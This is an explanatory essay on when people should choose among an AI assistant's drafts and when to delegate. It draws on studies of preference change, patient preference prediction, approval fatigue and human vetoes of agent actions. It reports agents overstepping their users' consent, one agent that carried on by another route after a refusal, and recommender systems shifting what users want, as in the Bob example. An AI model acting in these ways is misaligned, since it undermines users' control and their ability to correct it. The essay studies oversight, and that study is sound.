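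The same reasoning applies to facts, but the head teacher also has to realize which facts matter. Ellis and Huang describe a traveler who asks an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveler hadn't thought to rule out. Anyone looking at a list of flights would notice the layover at once.

Suppose the head teacher knows 200 things that might bear on a letter to parents. At half a minute each, typing them all would take 100 minutes. Reading four letters might take eight minutes, and letter B will remind her of the funeral because the two clash. She can then type the one fact that matters. In this case the menu mainly helps her see what to tell the assistant, and her pick matters less than what she says about it.

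A menu is less likely to remind her of something every draft leaves out. If the school's breakfast club will close a month before the school does, and none of the letters mentions it, nothing she reads contradicts what she knows. She might have remembered the club if she had written the letter from scratch.

Knowledge she can't put into words or doesn't disclose is harder to replace with instructions. She may not be able to say why a sentence sounds cold, but she can still choose a letter without it. If a social worker has told her in confidence about a child at the school, she can avoid a letter that would distress the family without telling the assistant why. But an assistant that learns from her choices might work out the reason if she rejects every draft that mentions a particular subject.

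### An assistant that reads the files

Many of these facts stop being private if the assistant remembers earlier conversations and can read the head teacher's email, calendar and documents. It might find the funeral notice in her inbox before she thinks of mentioning it. It could also find facts that would take effort to supply, if somebody has written them down. In Castro and colleagues' model, users share more when communicating is easier, and the output comes closer to what they want.

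The assistant still lacks information that was never recorded, such as a conversation at the school gate this morning, as well as tacit knowledge and material it isn't allowed to see. The last category can be large. The patient histories in the radiology study were already in writing, and radiologists typically have them, but Agarwal and colleagues explain that logistics and privacy law make them difficult to obtain for training an AI.

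An AI can also have access to a fact without using it. The bail algorithm did not use facts that were on the same page as its score. A current assistant can read that page, but it could still overlook one email among ten thousand or fail to connect a funeral notice with a metaphor in a letter. Comparing letters with equal predicted scores tests both for facts the assistant never had and for facts it read but did not use, because neither affects its predicted scores.

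Wider access creates a new problem for the chooser, who may count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose the odds that parents will want a public meeting are even, and an email multiplies them by four, which gives an 80% chance. If the assistant has already taken the email into account and the head teacher adjusts for it again, she arrives at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The more of her files the assistant reads, the more often she will make this mistake. She can avoid it only if she knows which facts the assistant used.

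### Designing advice for a person whose knowledge is unknown

A designer choosing which facts to show someone usually doesn't know what that person already knows. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study a system that picks out a few facts about each case and leaves the decision to a person. They prove that if the designer has no idea what else the person knows, the policy with the smallest expected error in the worst case is the one that would be best for someone who knows nothing else.

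The proof relies on the fact that, for a person who reasons correctly, extra information can lower the expected squared error but never raise it. The worst case is therefore a person with no private knowledge, and the policy designed for that person is by definition the best one for that case. The guarantee doesn't make it the best policy for a well-informed person, since it may use space on bus times that the head teacher already knows.

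The result holds only for what Guo and Spiess call a *sophisticated* reader, who considers why the system chose these facts and not others. Suppose the assistant always flags legal claims, and it flags one in letter D but none in letter A. A sophisticated reader concludes that letter A makes no legal claim. A *naive* reader notices the flag on D but concludes nothing about A. The guarantee fails for naive readers because they don't use all the information in front of them, so an extra fact can make their estimates worse.

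Guo and Spiess show how this can happen in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes. A naive reader estimated each home's value and other characteristics from the facts the system revealed. On a scale where the error with no facts is 1, revealing the same ten facts about every home reduced the error to 0.39, and revealing ten facts chosen separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Revealing all 43 available facts gave an error of 0.24, higher than with the ten chosen for each home.

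For the head teacher's menu, this suggests that the assistant should add a note beside each letter with the few points that would most surprise someone new to the school. Letter B compares the closure to a death, and letter D makes a claim about the law. The assistant can flag both without knowing about the funeral. With the note on letter B, the head teacher can connect the metaphor to the bereaved family even if she is too tired to read the whole letter.

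## Preferences that changed after training

Even if the assistant had read every file in the school, it would still rank letter C highest, because it learned the head teacher's preferences before she came to oppose the closure. "Preference change" covers four different things, and not all of them are reasons to ask her.

Her circumstances can change while her values stay the same. Since the bereavement, she has avoided letters that mention death because she has always wanted to spare families pain. She knows something the assistant doesn't, so telling it about the funeral may work as well as letting her choose among its proposals.

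She can also learn what she likes. Suppose she tries a letter written as questions and answers for the first time and likes it. Her earlier choices gave no sign of this, and she couldn't have put it in her instructions. Her choice among the proposals matters most for the first few letters of a new kind, because she learns what she likes by trying them. After a dozen such picks, the assistant can probably predict her taste.

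She can also revise her values, as she might have done about the closure after a year of listening to parents. Her old choices then accurately record a view she no longer holds. This is a better reason to ask her than the other changes are, because she signs the letter and has to defend it.

Finally, the assistant may have caused the change. If it has put a letter defending the council at the top of every menu for two years, she may have come to think such letters are normal. Her choice of one is then weak evidence that the letter is good.

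### The value of keeping a menu open

Economists have a formal account of why someone unsure of her future tastes should avoid committing early. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, took up the subject, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave it the form that economists still use. In Kreps's model a person first chooses a menu and later picks one thing from it. She never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and she may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps proves that someone who chooses in this way acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. A menu's value in the model is what Viappiani and Boutilier call its expected utility of selection:

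V(menu) = Σ (probability of a taste) × (value of the best option on the menu under that taste)

Suppose the head teacher will want letter A with probability 0.8 and letter B otherwise, and that getting the letter she wants is worth 1 point. Committing to A in advance is worth 0.8 points on average, and committing to B is worth 0.2. Offering her both letters is worth 1 point, as long as she picks the one she wants.

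This 20-percentage-point advantage shrinks if the assistant can update its prediction just before sending. For example, it might read her recent emails and find evidence that points to the right letter with the same accuracy whichever letter she wants.

| Accuracy of the new evidence | Assistant sends the letter she wants | Advantage of the live choice |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 80% | 20 points |
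| 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 10 points |
| 95% | 95% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99% | 1 point |

Evidence that is 70% accurate doesn't help, because even when it points to B, the chance that she wants B rises only from 20% to 37%, so the assistant should still send A. Better evidence does help. If she picks the wrong letter 5% of the time because she is tired or in a hurry, the assistant chooses better than she does once the evidence is more than 95% accurate.

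The formula multiplies how likely a taste is by how much it matters, and Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models can't separate the two. For example, a 20% chance of a taste that makes the right letter worth 10 extra points adds 2 points to a menu, and so does an 80% chance of a taste that makes it worth 2.5 extra points. If the head teacher insists on seeing a menu, the assistant can't tell whether she expects to change her mind or fears an unlikely change that would matter a lot.

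Kreps's chooser also knows that her tastes might change. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare the menus a person chooses with what she later picks from them. They work out when these choices show that she correctly foresaw her later tastes, and when they show that she completely overlooked some. A head teacher who never imagined turning against the closure would have seen no reason to keep letter A available.

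### How often patients' wishes change

The best evidence on how people's wishes about serious matters change comes from medicine, where researchers ask ill people the same questions again after weeks or months. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies with 5,711 patients. The questions concerned life-sustaining treatment, preferred place of death, and whether patients cared more about living longer or living comfortably. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their wishes at least once.

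*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that an earlier, more reassuring review by Auriemma and colleagues found that most patients' preferences were stable, with unpredictable changes in about 30%. Murali and colleagues attribute such findings of stability to studies that asked patients only twice within a short time. Among the 15 better studies in their own review, the share of patients whose preferences had changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

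The wishes themselves may not have kept changing. Suppose a patient's wish stays the same, but she gives the opposite answer 10% of the time because of a bad night or a misread question. If researchers ask her twice, she will contradict herself 18% of the time. If they ask seven times, the most in any study in the review, she will contradict herself at least once 52% of the time. Murali and colleagues found no clear effect of the time between assessments or the length of the study. That is surprising if people's values drift slowly, but 15 studies are too few to rule out such an effect.

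The changes were related to what was happening to the patients, so random error does not fully explain them. Several studies linked the changes to health, depression or distress, and how well patients understood their prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment. In the terms used for the head teacher, many of these patients had new circumstances or new beliefs about their circumstances, but may have kept the same values. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and rely less on wishes recorded in advance.

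Some preferences also change less than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about the importance of extending life, but at least 80% were consistent about each of five other aims, such as staying comfortable or independent. An assistant might rely for years on the head teacher's wish to include bus times, but her view of the closure might change within a term.

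### Do people expect to change?

If people underestimate how much they will change, they will too readily give up the chance to choose later. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a series of studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study on preferences, 7,130 people named their favorite music, food, hobby and kind of vacation, and their best friend. Some then said which of these had been different ten years earlier, and others predicted which would be different ten years later. People of any given age predicted fewer changes than people ten years older remembered.

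In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the psychologist Christian Jarrett objected that the studies relied on people's memories of their earlier selves. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. People are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was, and for personality the researchers could compare remembered change with measured change. A separate group of 3,808 Americans took a personality test twice, about nine years apart, and their two results agreed at 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no change. In the studies, people's current and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, while their current and predicted personalities agreed at 0.65. People therefore seem to remember past change about accurately but predict too little future change, although the comparison involved different people and different questionnaires.

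A later dispute used predictions and outcomes from the same people. In a long-running American study, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and rated it again nine years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that the ratings changed more than people had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found the same among 2,390 participants, whose ratings changed by 0.97 points on average against a predicted 0.82. But only 36% of participants had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Part of the average gap may also be noise, since random variation between two ratings counts as change but isn't something people predict.

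The evidence that people underestimate change is now better for personality, though personality, like life satisfaction, isn't a preference. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. Participants rated the main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. Yet in long-term surveys of 166,971 people, average trait levels changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The participants were judging people in general, so this doesn't show that they misjudge themselves.

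On average, people probably somewhat underestimate how much they will change, though there are many exceptions. If the assistant asks the head teacher once whether it may send letters without showing her a menu of options, her answer will reflect how settled she feels that day, which is a poor basis for a permission with no end date.

### A prediction that stands in for a patient

Medical ethicists have considered replacing a patient's choice with a prediction. When a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, doctors ask relatives, who misjudge what the patient would want in about a third of hypothetical cases. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the *patient preference predictor* that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences to estimate a patient's wishes from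 characteristics such as age and religion. Doctors and relatives could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that applies unless a relative objects, or as a default that only compelling reasons can override.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records, which would make it closer to the head teacher's assistant. The first working predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), was simpler. It used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation, and was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than their partners were. The test compared predictions with survey answers, so it does not show whether people would give the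 same answers once they were ill.

Even the predictor's defenders would defer to a patient who is able to decide. When a patient isn't, Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order. Doctors should first follow wishes the patient expressed earlier, ideally in a written advance directive. If there are none, they should follow the patient's presumed wishes, which a predictor might help identify. If they can't determine those either, they should act in the patient's best interests.

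One reason for this order is that an expressed wish is better evidence than an inferred one, and the other is authority. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that a competent person's choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". On this view, even a correct prediction that the head teacher would pick letter C doesn't authorize anyone to send it in her name. This is a good reason to ask her about matters that are hers to decide, but it would apply even if her choice never changed which letter was sent, so it isn't evidence that her choice catches mistakes.

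Changing preferences weaken the case for ranking a directive above a prediction. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a patient may have signed her directive eight years ago, whereas a personalized predictor could draw on what she wrote last month. If wishes change as much as Murali and colleagues found, the prediction may sometimes be closer to what she would choose now. Funer and Hempeler would still give priority to what she deliberately decided, and would rather use AI to help people write and revise directives. The two sides come closest on a suggestion that Earp and colleagues welcome from their critics. As in the head teacher's arrangement, the predictor would draft a directive, and the patient would approve or edit it while she can still decide.

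Predictions about a patient's preferences are harder to check than predictions about the head teacher's, because the head teacher's assistant can show her a menu and find out what she wants now. If a patient dies, nobody can check the prediction with her. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer doesn't settle what she would have said before. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* adds that a model may predict a patient's present preferences about a future illness, when doctors need the preferences she will have when she is ill.

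### Would more frequent retraining close the gap?

The simplest way to handle changing preferences is to retrain the assistant regularly. Suppose the head teacher's standard has a 2% chance of changing each month, and each retraining fully updates the assistant to her current standard. With yearly retraining, an average of about 11% of her letters would follow an outdated standard. Retraining every six months would cut this to about 6%, and monthly retraining to 1%.

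Those figures assume that the developers retrain on her choices. If they retrain a shared model on feedback from millions of users, it will follow changes in what people generally approve of, and one head teacher's change of mind will hardly affect it. In stating that it may train on users' conversations, OpenAI gives no date by which a user's new preference will reach the model. A personal record of her picks, updated after every letter, would reflect her new preference much sooner.

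But the assistant can only learn from new choices if she makes some. If it consulted her on only one letter in a hundred, along the lines of Christiano's scheme, and she sent two letters a week, she would go about a year between answers, and the assistant would keep defending closures until then. Her old choices will also outnumber the new ones for a long time. If the record holds 200 choices from before she changed her mind and 10 from after, and all count equally, the assistant will keep predicting her old taste. Giving recent choices more weight fixes this, but it also discounts good evidence about tastes that haven't changed.

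Frequent retraining therefore narrows the gap mainly by making better use of live choices. It could justify showing her fewer menus in routine cases, where little changes from one letter to the next, but for a closure, an important change may have happened since the last update.

### When the later self is the worse judge

A person choosing among an AI's proposals goes by what she wants at that moment, which can be worse than what she wanted before. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

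Kreps's model cannot describe Alice, because in it a larger menu is never worse. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends the model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. Suppose the menu contains letters A and B, plus a sarcastic letter about the council that is worth −2 points. If the head teacher sends the sarcastic letter one night in ten and otherwise picks what she wants, the menu is worth 0.7 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), which is less than the 0.8 from committing to A. If she removes the sarcastic letter beforehand, the menu is worth 1 again. Temptation is a good reason to remove the tempting option, or to wait until morning to send a letter she picks at eleven at night, and she still makes the choice in both cases.

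It is hard to tell a lapse from a change of mind. Alice might type the same request whether she is giving in to a craving or her health has improved and made the old rule pointless. An assistant that always enforces the earlier instruction treats every change as a lapse. It would treat the head teacher's new opposition to the closure as the result of a bad day and keep offering her letter C. Waiting helps, because a craving or a bad mood has usually passed by the next morning, while a revised value usually hasn't. For the patients in Murali and colleagues' review who misunderstood their prognosis, explaining the prognosis and asking again would be better than following either answer.

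### When the proposer caused the change

Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that change what people want. The usual model of a machine that learns by reward scores every action with one fixed function, but theirs has a function for each *cognitive state* the person could be in, meaning everything that affects her judgments, including beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change her state, so an action that scores badly in her current state can score well in a later one.

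In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would never want to see them, even if he later came to believe them, and he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further exposure at +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. If someone then offered Bob a choice between ordinary news and conspiracy theories, he would pick the conspiracy theories and so approve of the influence that changed him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with two states and an irreversible change between them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the changed person gives a higher average score in the long run than the original person ever would.

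Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Sticking to the person's original standard also has problems. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, so it encourages those patterns, and he may never question them. Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that keeps following his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Periodic retraining doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because Bob, once converted, will ask for more of the same.

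Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | It locks in old views, as with Charlie, or makes Derek miserable |
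| The person as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing her | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person right now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait |
| One standard that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still lead her away from it |
| Every standard she could come to hold, all of which must prefer the system to its absence | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

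A live choice reflects what the person prefers at that moment, so it is open to the problem in Bob's case. Suppose two years of menus have persuaded the head teacher that a letter should always defend the council. She picks letter C, as the assistant predicted, and the record shows perfect agreement. Removing her choice wouldn't help, because the assistant would then send letter C itself, based on the same two years of picks. It could instead use her choices from before she had an assistant, but those would miss anything she has rightly learned since.

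Some influence is welcome, too. If the assistant's drafts taught the head teacher to put the bus times first, she may be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe harmful influence under one story and desirable influence under another, so we can't separate the two with a formula. They detect influence by comparing a person's preferences with what those preferences would have become if the system had done nothing. For the head teacher, that means checking whether the preferences of colleagues who write their own letters have changed in the same way.

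The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' proposal for avoiding the choice between the head teacher's earlier and later selves. Letter C is worth 8 points to her if she wants to defend the closure and 2 if she doesn't, while letter A is worth 4 and 9. If a letter she wrote by herself would be worth 3 either way, A passes the test because both its scores are above 3, and C fails because one of its scores is only 2. If her own letter would be worth 5 either way, A and C both fail because each has a score below 5, and the assistant should leave her to write the letter herself.

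## Vetoing a rare bad option

If the head teacher noticed the false statement about school places in letter D, she would refuse the letter, whether or not she wants to defend the closure. Her veto can be useful even if the assistant predicts her tastes so well that she never picks a better letter than its top choice. But most letters contain no such error, checking them takes time, and she will sometimes refuse a letter that was fine.

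The average value of the veto for each letter is

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G − cost

- p is the share of letters that are bad.
- d is her catch rate, the share of the bad letters that she refuses.
- L is the loss she avoids by refusing a bad letter.
- f is the share of good letters that she refuses by mistake.
- G is what a good letter is worth.
- The cost is her time and effort, in the same units.

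Compared with the fallback, sending the letter is worth either G or −L. This is the same choice as in the off-switch game with a proposal that has those two possible values.

Suppose 1 letter in 100 is bad, a bad letter does 50 points of damage, a good one is worth 1 point, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones. Of 1,000 letters, 10 are bad. If she catches 13.6% of those, she avoids 68 points of damage on average and gives up about 30 points by refusing good letters, so the veto is worth 0.038 points a letter before cost. If she catches only 5%, she avoids 25 points of damage and gives up the same 30, so the veto loses 0.005 points a letter. She breaks even at a catch rate of 5.9%.

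Leaving out the cost, the veto pays when

d / f > (1 − p) × G / (p × L)

The right side is 1.98 in the example, so she has to be about twice as likely to refuse a bad letter as a good one. If she refused letters at random, d would equal f, and her veto would help only if the right side were below 1. In that case the average letter would do more harm than good, and she should stop using the assistant.

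### One dangerous command in a coding session

The two catch rates in the example come from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, which compared people with Claude Code's automated check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

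Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. In the example above, a veto at the early catch rate gains 0.055 points per decision, and one at the late rate loses a little.

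Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. If the people who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, some of the fall may reflect differences between the two groups rather than fatigue.

The testers also had nothing at stake because they were not working on their own code. A developer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to support a change to the product. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment gives a value for d but not for f. The 3% in the example is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use.

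Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. But a model graded the sessions, and people with different habits or riskier tasks may have chosen different modes.

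On one set of tests in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the automated check blocked the command that did the damage in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, so the 89% is not a general catch rate either. It also wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless counterparts, so on that set d equalled f and the check was no better than random refusal.

### What people add to an automated check

Anthropic reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

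| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 116 commands that the check allowed show how much a human reviewer would add. Testers refused 6 of them, a *conditional catch rate* of 5.2%. Together, the check and the testers stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

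If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. They caught six. They also caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, so the ones that got past it seem to have been harder for people too. Because six is a small number, the true share that testers would catch among commands that get past the check could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%.

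A good filter also makes bad options rarer for the person who reviews what remains. If 1 option in 100 is bad and the filter removes 89% of the bad ones, about 1 in 900 of the remaining options is bad. With the same L, G and f as before, a person who catches 5.2% of these bad options avoids 0.003 points of damage per decision but loses 0.030 points by refusing good options. She would have to catch 54% of the bad options the filter missed to break even.

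Her veto could still be worthwhile if the damage, L, were much larger. At a conditional catch rate of 5.2%, L has to exceed about 520 points, so a tired human reviewer behind a good filter is worth having only if the bad options are disastrous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed.

The testers may also be a poor guide to what a real user adds. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which Anthropic ran the automated check on 52 real actions where the agent went further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to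 let it overwrite the project's history.

A real user knows what she meant, unlike a tester hired to work on somebody else's project, so her conditional catch rate on errors about consent could be well above 5.2%. Anthropic found some of the 52 actions because an employee had refused them.

### Why a refusal is not a catch

It is tempting to read the refusal rates of Claude Code users, 3% for permission prompts and 39% for plans, as catch rates, but they count every refusal, including refusals of good options. In terms of the formula, the refusal rate is

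p × d + (1 − p) × f

In the example with 1,000 letters and a catch rate of 13.6%, the head teacher refuses about 31 letters, of which 1.4, or about 1 in 23, are bad. If her catch rate falls to 5%, she refuses about 30 letters, of which 1 in 60 is bad. Her catch rate has fallen by nearly two-thirds, but her refusal rate has only gone from 3.1% to 3.0%, so someone who monitored only her refusal rate would not notice the change.

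People may reject a plan because it leaves out a step, solves the wrong problem, or gives them a better idea. The 39% shows that many users read plans and disagree with them, but it doesn't show how many would notice a harmful step in a plan they otherwise liked. Plans may also need correcting more often than commands do.

Still, the size of the gap suggests that people keep paying attention to some questions after they stop paying attention to others. A user usually reviews a plan before the work starts, and she has a view on what she wants done. Permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, in the middle of other work, and most concern routine commands. At the end of a long day, the head teacher would probably still think about whether a letter should defend the closure, but she might not think about the fortieth request to let the assistant open a spreadsheet.

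Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users have not turned off.

People who have to approve one thing after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a particular problem for assistants trained on such approvals, because they will learn that users like proposals they were actually just too tired to refuse.

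A refusal can also fail to stop the agent. One person interviewed for the same study refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

Asking reviewers for approval less often can reduce fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, although most people think that guard is safer. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 requests and 5% after that, she catches about 6% of those spread evenly over 500 requests. A guard that refers only five actions a day keeps her near 17%, so she catches more overall if those five include more than about a third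 of the dangerous actions.

The guard then has to decide which actions are risky, and people don't fully agree on that. In the same study, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A catch rate therefore depends partly on whose labels define a bad option. This matters less for the false sentence in letter D, which a lawyer could check, than for a metaphor that some parents would find moving and others tasteless.

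### Why people miss rare errors

Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because people also miss things they seldom see. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target that was sometimes absent. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

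Signal detection theory, the usual account of such decisions, separates two possible causes. A reader may be less able to tell bad letters from good ones (lower *sensitivity*), or she may need more evidence before she calls a letter bad (a higher *criterion*). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised people's criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a large shift, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished and that the true shift is smaller.

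A small model shows how raising the criterion affects a veto. Suppose the head teacher sees some amount of evidence that each letter is bad. For good letters, this evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for bad letters the mean is 2. She refuses any letter whose evidence is above her criterion. The last column uses the earlier values, with 1% of letters bad, L = 50 and G = 1.

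| Criterion | Bad letters caught | Good letters refused | Value of the veto before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 76% | 10% | 0.28 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

If half the letters were bad, a criterion of 1.0 would give her the fewest mistakes. If 1% are bad, 3.3 gives the fewest, because at 1.0 nearly all her mistakes would be refusals of good letters. So if both kinds of mistake matter equally, it makes sense for her to be more reluctant to refuse when bad letters are rare. But if approving a bad letter does 50 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the best criterion is about 1.3, and a reader who only tries to be right as often as possible loses most of the value of her veto.

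Rarity affects professionals too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists saw contained cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a session where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the session. At least one reader in the session found each of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, and all six found 7 of them, so the signs were visible.

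The clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. False alarms were also somewhat less common in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), as expected if the radiologists applied a higher criterion there, though the difference could be due to chance.

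Particular kinds of error can be much rarer than errors in general. The head teacher may see a spelling mistake every week but a false statement about the law only once in several years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a game in which players inspect baggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An automated filter adds to the problem by making bad options rarer. In the earlier example, it reduced their share from 1% to 0.11%, which is about as rare as the items that players mostly missed.

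Some of these misses are easy to repair. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often knew that a target was there but had already pressed the wrong button in haste. When people could correct their last response, they caught many of these mistakes. This is a reason for the head teacher to hold each letter for a few minutes after she approves it. The delay will help only if she noticed the false sentence in the first place.

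Other repairs have worked less well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither making people wait before they answered nor showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at removed the effect. The effect did disappear in one experiment where people had to point to the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. But when a later experiment then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned for that second decision.

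A menu allows both kinds of question. If the head teacher is asked which of the four letters is most likely to contain a legal error, she may well point to letter D. She then has to decide whether its sentence about school places is wrong, and she may let it through because such sentences have nearly always been right before.

Becker and colleagues tried adding known targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, all or half of which contained a T, the students found more of the rare targets in the original 250 without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that looked like the added ones. Planting spelling mistakes would therefore do little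 to help the head teacher notice a false statement about the law.

The kind of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift in criterion larger, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* tested the opposite kind of feedback, falsely telling people that they had missed cancers. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, so both d and f in the formula went up.

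### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

Reading a letter is very different from finding a T among Ls. An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, came much closer to the head teacher's task. In a simulation, twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before sending it. Four drafts contained planted errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

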